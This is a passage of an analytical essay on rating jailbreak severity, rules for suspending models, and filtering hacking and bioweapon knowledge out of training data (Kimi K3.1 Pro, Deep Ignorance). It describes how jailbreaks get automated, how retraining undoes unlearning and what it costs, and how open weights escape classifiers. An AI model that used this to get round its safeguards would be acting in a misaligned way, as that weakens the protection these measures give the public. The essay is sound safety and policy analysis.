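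Assessors may raise the initial level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they may not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in common software, if the developer can't fix the jailbreak soon, or if combining it with other known jailbreaks makes it much worse.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks is rated CJS-4, while a simple attack of a kind found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the jailbreak Amazon reported would also be CJS-0. But Anthropic drew up the scale after the dispute and had an obvious interest in one that would rate that jailbreak as trivial.

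### One jailbreak, scored twice

Suppose an expert spends months developing a jailbreak for Fable 5. It lets the model find and exploit flaws that no other public model can, in many kinds of software, but using it takes skilled prompting and many retries. The expert tells only Anthropic. Before Anthropic can block the jailbreak, someone else discovers the same technique and builds it into a free program. The user types a plain request, and the program does all the prompting and retrying.

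| Axis | Secret expert technique | Free automated tool |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High | High |
| Breadth | High | High |
| Ease of weaponization | Low | High |
| Discoverability | Zero | Full score |
| Overall level | Lower | Probably CJS-4 |

Automation leaves capability gain and breadth unchanged because the jailbroken model can do only what it could before. Automation does raise ease of weaponization, because users no longer need skill with language models. Publication raises discoverability from zero to the maximum. The finished tool closely resembles the public prompt that Anthropic rates as critical.

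If the same free tool got only help that weaker models already give, it would be rated CJS-0, even if millions of people downloaded it. That rating makes sense for deciding whether to suspend Fable 5, since attackers could use the weaker models instead.

A jailbreak's discoverability score can jump from zero to the maximum as soon as someone uploads a program that automates it, and a developer that had given the repair low priority would then be too late. A cautious assessor could score every jailbreak twice, once as it stands and once as if it were a public automated tool. When the two scores are far apart, the developer should probably use the higher one, at least if the technique looks easy to automate.

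The draft also lowers a jailbreak's rating too much when the technique is hard to find. A technique that takes months of specialist work scores zero on discoverability, even if criminals did the work and already have the technique. An assessor can raise the overall level in such a case, but only after learning who has the technique.

The scale may also underrate help for beginners. Under its definition, capability gain depends on whether the jailbreak is useful to hacking experts "and not only novices". But a fully automated jailbreak matters most for non-experts, and a model can be very dangerous in their hands even if it teaches experts nothing. Mitchell writes that a jailbreak can also count as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources an attack takes. Assessors would need to apply that criterion consistently and state whether they are comparing the jailbroken model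 with the tools an expert has or those a beginner can use.

It is also unclear whether other companies' jailbroken models belong in the baseline. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were cheap to jailbreak in July. If assessors count what those models can do once jailbroken as "widely available", weak safeguards at one company will lower the severity rating of jailbreaks at another. That might accurately reflect how much danger a new jailbreak adds, but it would also give every developer an excuse to leave jailbreaks unrepaired if a competitor had left similar ones open.

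### Lessons from rating software flaws

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Security teams have used CVSS for nearly two decades, and Resilient Cyber argues that it works well as a common language but poorly for deciding what to fix first. CVSS leaves out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, whether attackers can reach the affected system, and whether they can automate the attack. The commentary cites research that found that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based repair rules for federal agencies with a method that takes more context into account.

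Anthropic's draft handles automation better than CVSS does, because a jailbreak that takes little effort to use gets a higher score. But the draft doesn't account for where the model is deployed. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot may produce only embarrassing text, while the same technique could do great damage through an agent that controls a company's servers. Resilient Cyber suggests that businesses will have to add this context themselves, and expects that most won't.

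Evidence of actual use would help too. For software flaws, a separate system estimates the chance that someone will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. A developer could make a similar estimate for jailbreaks by monitoring how many accounts send prompts that resemble a known technique. This estimate would miss jailbreaks that nobody has reported, but it could show which known ones attackers are using.

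Who does the scoring may matter more than the formula. Gleave and co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to FAR.AI's reports but dispute how severe the jailbreaks are, set their own deadlines for fixing them, and don't promise to act. A shared scale would make such disputes easier to settle, but not if the developer has the final say on every score. Capability gain is especially easy to dispute, because a developer can usually find an existing tool that does part of what the jailbroken model did.

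The scale has begun to spread beyond Anthropic. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. A common system for the forum's members would be clearly better than a separate one for each company, because governments and researchers would not have to translate between them.

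It wouldn't make the scoring independent, since the forum's members build the models whose jailbreaks they would be rating. It would also leave out xAI, which isn't a member. Resilient Cyber would prefer that an established security organisation host the scale, such as OWASP, a non-profit that is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The writer is a founding member of that project and so has a stake in the answer, but the argument is sound, because few people would trust safety ratings that companies gave their own products.

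### A rule against every jailbreak

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new models. The government's letter didn't set out a standard, so this may not have been the one it applied. But the argument is still useful for judging whether a rule of "no jailbreaks" could work.

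There is strong evidence that every current model would fail a strict rule against jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 by 30 June 2026, but a strict rule would also ban narrow jailbreaks, and Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to those. In Gray Swan's tests, single attempts to get help with chemical weapons occasionally succeeded even against GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in November.

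There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that developers could ever comply. According to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that extends Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of formal systems, to the guardrails around AI models. Vassilev concludes that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible hostile prompt.

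A proof that some successful prompt exists rules out perfect safeguards but not very good ones, because it doesn't establish how long the prompt takes to find. A model is safe enough for most purposes if the search takes ten years, but not if an automated attacker can finish it in an afternoon. A regulator could therefore ask that no jailbreak be easy to find, and test this by running a good automated attacker on a fixed budget.

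A strict rule against jailbreaks could be justified even if every model would fail it. If a model could help beginners cause mass deaths and nobody could make its safeguards hold, it would be right to keep it from the public, even if the same rule applied to every company. But for most of what Fable 5 does, the possible harm is much smaller, and withdrawing the model is a large loss to its users. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to it. A rule that allows no jailbreaks is therefore easier to defend for a few extreme abilities than for a whole general-purpose model.

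A strict rule would also create bad incentives. A developer that searched hard for jailbreaks in its own model would find more reasons to suspend it, so it would have an incentive to search less. Any competitor could take a model offline by reporting one trivial jailbreak. Researchers who rely on a model for their own work might not report the jailbreaks they find. As a result, more jailbreaks would stay unfixed and available to people who don't report them.

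Automation would make a strict rule unworkable even if developers repaired jailbreaks quickly. Suppose that new jailbreaks arrive at random, an average of λ a day, and that each takes r days to repair. If the model has to stay offline whenever any known jailbreak is unrepaired, the share of time it is available is

e^(−λr)

The Fable 5 controls lasted 18 days, from 12 June to 30 June, though much of that time may have gone to review and negotiation. The table shows what would happen if there were one new jailbreak a day and either all of them or only the serious ones led to a suspension.

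| Jailbreaks that lead to suspension | Model available if each takes 18 days | Model available if each takes 1 day |
|---|---:|---:|
| All of them | Almost never | 37% of the time |
| One in ten | 17% | 90% |
| One in a hundred | 84% | 99% |

If a new jailbreak appeared every day, a strict rule would keep the model offline most of the time, even if each repair took only a day. A rule that applied to one jailbreak in a hundred could work. But a business could hardly depend on a model that went offline for 18 days several times a year, so fast decisions matter about as much as a sensible threshold.

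### A rule that depends on severity

Under a rule based on severity, a developer might fix low-severity jailbreaks in batches, work on high-severity ones immediately, and restrict the model only for critical ones. Anthropic has already promised to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the highest severity, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. It is also setting up a round-the-clock team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports.

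People couldn't keep scoring new jailbreaks by hand every day for long, but software could do much of the scoring. It could estimate capability gain by giving the same task to weaker models and checking whether they succeed. It could measure breadth by trying the jailbreak on a standard list of hacking tasks, and ease of weaponization by counting the attempts needed. Discoverability is harder to score because nobody knows what attackers have found in private. One rough measure is how quickly the developer's own automated attacker finds the jailbreak without hints. If it takes an hour, outsiders have probably found the jailbreak too.

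The bigger problem is that the scale rates one technique at a time. Suppose a tool makes a new jailbreak for every request, and each jailbreak works on a single vulnerability. Each would score zero for breadth, and a developer could rate a thousand of them as minor while the tool's users got help with a thousand different attacks. Anthropic lets assessors raise a jailbreak's level when it links up with other findings, which could cover this case, but they would have to notice the pattern first.

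Rating the tool itself would be better. Its breadth is the range of tasks for which it can find a working jailbreak, and its discoverability depends on how easily people can get the tool, whether or not its individual jailbreaks are public. A free tool that worked reliably across many dangerous hacking tasks would be CJS-4 even if each of its jailbreaks worked only once. To lower that rating, the model's developer would have to show that the tool no longer works or now takes much longer, not just that individual jailbreaks have been blocked.

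A suspension shouldn't be the only response available to a government. While Anthropic trained its new classifier, it could have sent every request involving computer code to Opus 4.8 and kept Fable 5 running for everything else. Programmers would have lost the better model for a few weeks. This works only if the system can recognise code even in a jailbroken request, which is probably easier than judging whether the request's purpose is harmful.

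Developers and customers would also need to know in advance what level of jailbreak leads to a restriction, who decides, and how to appeal. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts. But *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework in August for evaluating frontier AI and isn't releasing it. There are good reasons to keep test questions and jailbreak details secret, but those reasons don't apply to the threshold for taking a model offline.

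## Kimi K3.1 Pro and the case for keeping dangerous capabilities out of models

A government can order a company to suspend a hosted model, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, the files needed to run it. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to decide before release which abilities the model should have. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. This made the released model somewhat worse at hacking, but it was still very good at it. Experiments on smaller models suggest that removal can work better for biology.

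### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. In post-training, a developer takes a model that has already learned from a huge body of text and trains it further on particular tasks.

As this training increased, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the general data from the middle stage of training and to security tasks among the model's practice exercises. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

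It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%.

Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The new training would therefore have added 57.2 percentage points, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gave K3 a similarly low score of 32% on a different test of exploit development.

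The one-sixth figure may understate the effect, because a model that scores 90.5% has little room to score higher. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. On a log-odds scale, which stretches differences near the top, the removal undid about 27% of the gain.

But a persistent attacker could make up much of the difference by trying more times. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the released model would succeed on about 42% of attempts, and five attempts would solve about 94% of the tasks, more than the unfiltered version solved in three. Extra attempts would help less than this because some tasks are harder than others, but software can keep trying for as long as someone pays for it.

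### Why so much hacking ability remained

General coding skill probably supplied most of the rest. Finding a flaw requires reading code closely, predicting what it will do with unusual input, running it and trying again, as programmers do when they fix bugs. A developer can delete every article about cyberattacks from a model's training data and still teach it these skills through ordinary coding practice.

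Moonshot's test also depended more on skill than on remembered facts, because the model received the source code containing the flaw, and the hint helped it look in the right place. Removing written knowledge has little effect when the task contains most of what the model needs to know.

Another possible explanation is that Moonshot's filter missed some security material. K3.1 Pro also presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security from its original training text, since Moonshot reported removing data only from later stages. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. If that is true, K3 may have picked up some hacking skill from answers that looked like ordinary programming.

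Moonshot could test these explanations by training a smaller model from scratch without security text and then giving it the usual coding practice. If that model also became good at writing exploits, general coding skill would be enough to explain the result.

### What the public release adds

Anyone can now download the weights of Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* from its page. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), far too many for an ordinary computer, but people can rent servers that will run it. Moonshot can't run a classifier or ban anyone on those servers, and Struppek and colleagues needed only a few lines of text to get past the model's own refusals. Users can also retrain the model, and the unfiltered version's score shows that they could recover at least 9.5 points.

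Moonshot defends K3.1 Pro's release by saying that closed models that came out at least three months earlier still outperform it. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that the company says it doesn't want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot adds that open weights help organisations secure their own software, including old systems that few people check.

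Comparison with other open models suggests that the removal helped somewhat. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks. An unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score, but the released version did not.

Independent tests by AISI were less reassuring. They found that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach the level of Claude Mythos 5, though neither model completed the hardest test network. So even after the removal, anyone could download roughly the hacking ability that Anthropic had restricted to vetted partners five months earlier.

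Moonshot's standard also seems too weak, because the closed models it uses for comparison have safeguards. An open model can be less capable than all of them and still greatly increase what an unvetted person can do. Automated jailbreaking would strengthen Moonshot's argument, because if anyone could jailbreak the best closed models on demand, an open model slightly behind them would add little to what people could already do.

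The earlier made-up example shows roughly how much a developer would have to remove to make up for an open release. Automated jailbreaking let 180 of the 1,000 would-be attackers get help from a hosted model, but if the developer publishes the weights, all 1,000 can. Removal would then have to take away 82% of the help the model gives to keep the added harm from rising, and 99.6% to return it to the level before automation, when only four people got help. A benchmark score doesn't translate directly into help for attackers, but Moonshot's removal clearly fell far short of both figures.

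### Filtering biology out of the training data

Removal has a better chance in biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge consists of particular facts found in relatively few documents. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained without such documents would stay ignorant of their contents. The researchers worked mainly at EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and at the UK AI Security Institute.

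They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from all of the data. For the others, the researchers filtered out documents related to biological weapons, in up to two steps:

1. Software searched each document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look and went straight into the training data.
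2. A small classifier read the rest and removed those that seemed to be about the dangerous subjects rather than ordinary biology.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. Using the classifier in the final stage reduced the share removed there to about 5%, because it classified nearly half of the flagged documents as safe to keep. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

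O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model doesn't see the options together. On the second version, the filtered models did about as well as chance.

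The filtered models showed no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense outside biology. The researchers tested ordinary biology only at school and college level, so their results are weak evidence of what a working virologist would lose.

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a classifier to find and remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the rest. They report that this cut accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% relative to chance while preserving useful abilities.

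The absolute change was small. A web summary also titled *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* gives the scores as 33.7% before filtering and 30.8% after. If the questions had four options, guessing would score 25%, and the reduction would be

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%

The unfiltered model did only slightly better than random guessing, so the filter had little knowledge to remove. The result shows that filtering works to some extent, but it doesn't show how much dangerous knowledge would remain in a model that started out with a lot.

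### Filtering before training and unlearning afterwards

Filtering prevents a model from learning something, while unlearning tries to suppress knowledge the model already has. Unlearning is more convenient because a developer can apply it to a finished model instead of training a new one. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with a leading unlearning method called circuit breaking, which trains the model so that text about a dangerous subject scrambles its internal processing but harmless text does not.

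The two methods worked about equally well against attackers who could only send prompts. They differed much more when attackers could retrain the model or supply the missing facts.

| What the attacker does | Filtered model | Model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains it on text related to biological weapons | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Loses its protection much sooner |
| Retrains it on unrelated text | Stays ignorant | Quickly loses its protection |
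| Puts a passage containing the answer in the prompt | Answers well | Resists answering |
| Retrains it and also supplies the passage | Protection fails | Protection fails |

Unlearning seems to leave much of the knowledge in the model, and a little retraining can recover it. Attackers could undo earlier unlearning methods within several hundred training steps. Even an honest company might remove the protection by accident when it retrains its copy on its own documents.

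O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is few in absolute terms. The retraining used 305 million tokens, about one for every 1,800 in the original training data, and took 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost $136 at an assumed $4 per chip per hour. Retraining a model the size of K3.1 Pro would cost far more. The researchers think good data may be a bigger obstacle than computing, because the test and documents they used cost over $200,000 to produce, and a collection of truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble.

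But only one group has to do this work. If a well-funded group restored the missing knowledge to an open-weight model and published the result, everyone else could download it. The same is true of an automated jailbreaking tool.

Unlearning is more useful for a hosted model, because an attacker who can only send prompts can't retrain it. EleutherAI's blog post about the research, *Deep Ignorance*, says that suppressing knowledge is plausible only where users must go through an interface the developer monitors. Filtering and circuit breaking together did best across the attacks that O'Brien and colleagues tried, so a developer that has the resources for both should probably use both.

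The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, but this often raised their test scores. They suspect that the biology-style documents helped the models guess better. It may therefore be hard to make a model reliably wrong about one subject, which is a reason for caution about Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that plausible but wrong answers could deter misuse.

### The argument for an absent ability

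If software can defeat refusals and classifiers on demand, the only abilities that stay out of an attacker's reach are those the model lacks.

In the uplift model of Clymer and colleagues, safeguards only delay an attacker, and automation can eliminate that delay. Removing dangerous capabilities from an AI model makes an attacker less likely to succeed after getting past the safeguards, however quickly that happens.

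A model without dangerous knowledge is also safer when its other safeguards aren't running. Someone who steals a model's weights or downloads an open model doesn't get classifiers. Anthropic's classifiers were off for almost a year in its contractors' conversations.

Ordinary users could benefit too. If a model contained little dangerous biological knowledge, its developer could loosen classifiers like the one that reacted to Gleave's question about sake, and might need to store and review fewer conversations.

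All of this depends on how much of the ability is gone. K3.1 Pro solves 81% of the tasks, so a safety case couldn't rest on its inability to hack. Partial removal can still be worthwhile. In the made-up example, removing three quarters of the help the model gives would cut the added harm from automated jailbreaking from 1.44 events a year to 0.36. To get the same result from monitoring, the developer would have to stop 95% of the people who can jailbreak the model instead of 80%.

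Removal also does little to prevent harms that need no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. A model that can write a persuasive letter can also write a scam, and no filter could remove only the second ability.

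### Doctors and defenders

The people who most need the removed knowledge often work to protect others. A vaccine researcher may need to know how a virus spreads between animals, and a security team needs to know how attackers break into systems.

In biology, a careful filter could spare most of these people. A doctor who treats an unusual infection needs to know its symptoms and which drugs work, but not how to produce the organism. A crude filter would remove both kinds of information, because documents on the two subjects share many words, such as "pathogen", which was on the list that O'Brien and colleagues used. A precise classifier is therefore important, and the researchers think building better ones is mainly an engineering problem.

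Some specialists would still lose capabilities they need. They are fairly few, and many work for universities, hospitals or companies that a developer can check. Vetted access could serve most of them, though in an outbreak, health workers who have never applied for it might urgently need it.

Far more people need knowledge of hacking. Almost everyone who writes software has to find and fix flaws, and a working exploit is often the best proof that a flaw matters. Removing security text might make a model write less secure code, since the same text explains which mistakes to avoid. K3.1 Pro is still strong at programming, scoring 65.7% on a test of coding agents compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Moonshot compared versions with and without the removal only on exploits, so the results don't show how much defensive skill the model lost.

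### Looking up the missing facts

An attacker may be able to give the model the knowledge it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 biology questions from the summaries of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. A model that can search the web could find such passages by itself.

The researchers reply that if a search tool can find the information, the attacker could have found it without a model. This is only partly convincing, because in the trial by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, novices with AI and the internet did far better on difficult biology questions than novices with the internet alone. Both groups often had access to the facts, but the models could explain them and identify which ones mattered.

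The experiment may also make filtering look weaker than it is. The researchers designed the questions to be trivial for anyone who had read the summary. A real project requires combining findings from many papers, noticing contradictions between them, and working out why a procedure failed. A model with no background in the subject might do this badly even with a search tool.

A trial could settle much of this by giving one group of novices a filtered model with a search tool, another group the unfiltered model with the same tool, and a third only the internet. If the novices with the filtered model did no better than those with only the internet, filtering would be a strong defence even though the facts are public. If they did as well as those with the unfiltered model, filtering would add little for hosted models, most of which can search.

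A developer can make search harder to misuse by filtering dangerous results out of its search tool, or by using circuit breaking, which helped when the answer was in the prompt. Neither works for long on models with open weights, because users can connect their own tools and retrain the model.

### Working the missing facts out

A sufficiently capable model might use related knowledge it still has to reconstruct what the filter removed. O'Brien, who led the research, has since written that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models improve, and worries that companies treat it as a robust solution.

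The danger seems much greater in hacking than in biology. A model searching code for a flaw can test an idea within seconds, so it can rediscover a method of attack through trial and error even if its training data didn't describe it. In biology, many important facts about how a particular organism behaves come from experiments. A model may make a good guess, but someone has to check it in a laboratory, which can take weeks and requires skills that most beginners lack.

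That protection is incomplete because many facts about a dangerous virus resemble facts about its harmless relatives, and the general methods of molecular biology are the same for both. Anthropic warns that some abilities with both good and harmful uses may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

Larger experiments would help, but few are public. K3.1 Pro is about 400 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*, but Moonshot tested removing only hacking material, and only from the later stages of training. Neither result shows whether filtering out dangerous biology from the start of training would keep a frontier model from learning it. A bigger model may learn more from each document the filter misses, though a better classifier would miss fewer.

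The best evidence may be inside the companies. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered out "hazardous biosecurity knowledge" when it trained its open-weight model. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told the magazine that AI companies are very secretive about how they train their models. O'Brien and colleagues found that no developer that mentioned such filtering explained precisely what it had removed or how it had checked that the filtering worked.

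### If rivals keep the ability

Removing a dangerous capability from one company's model achieves little if another company releases an equally capable model that still has it. An attacker who wants help with hacking can choose DeepSeek's model over Moonshot's. Open weights make this worse because an unfiltered model can't be withdrawn once it is released, whereas a company can still strengthen weak safeguards on a model it hosts.

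Rivals are more likely to follow Moonshot's example in biology than in hacking. Few customers would notice that a chatbot knows less about dangerous pathogens, so a developer gives up little by removing that knowledge. A developer that removed enough coding skill to prevent hacking would lose many of its best customers to a competitor. Moonshot's limited removal, which kept general coding intact, may be about as much as a company will do voluntarily.

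Governments could require more. In October 2026 China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. The proposal was still open for comment when Baptista described it, and it is unclear whether the rules would cover the weights of a general-purpose model that is good at both tasks. A rule for biology would be easier to write, because a regulator could name the subjects to filter and test the model's knowledge of them before release.

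Even if some rivals don't follow, removing dangerous capabilities can delay misuse until someone releases an unfiltered model of the same quality. Delaying misuse matters most in hacking, but removal is least effective there.

### A filtered public model and a full one for vetted users

A developer could give the public a filtered model and keep an unfiltered one for vetted users. Even a complete jailbreak of the public model couldn't unlock the removed abilities, because the model would lack them. Claude Fable, by contrast, has the abilities of Claude Mythos behind its safeguards.

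The main disadvantage is cost. Filtering is cheap, but training two models separately from the start would mean paying for the most expensive stage of training twice. A developer could save money by training one model most of the way and then splitting it into two versions, much as Moonshot did for its comparison, but both versions would keep what the model had learned before the split.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper arrangement that makes use of filtering's main weakness, which is that a filtered model can still use facts that appear in the prompt. The developer could train only the filtered model and connect it to a library of sensitive documents when a vetted user signs in. The developer could update the library without retraining the model and cut off a user's access immediately. A virologist might still find this model worse than one trained thoroughly on the subject. Anthropic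 hopes that methods such as its experimental GRAM could eventually offer more robust control over who can use a dangerous ability, but it hasn't tested GRAM at frontier scale or applied it to any Claude model.

For biology, a filtered public model with a library for vetted users looks like the best of these options. Most people would lose little, and the specialists who need more are relatively easy to identify. The developer should still keep its classifiers, because filters miss some material and users may supply facts themselves. It would also have to guard the library closely, though someone who stole only the model's weights would not get the library.

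This arrangement would not work as well for hacking. A library can supply facts, but the dangerous ability is mostly skill in reading and testing code, which the public model needs for ordinary programming. A public model without that skill would fail the programmers who use it most. It makes more sense to leave the skill in and give vetted defenders the newest models first, so they can fix the worst software flaws before everyone else has access.

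Developers of open-weight models can't add classifiers later, so even a modest removal is better than none. Moonshot also set a useful example by publishing scores with and without the removal, and Maier suggests asking other developers to do the same. The score after removal matters most when a company is deciding whether to publish weights. Moonshot's removal lowered K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 points, but the model that attackers can now download still scores 81%.
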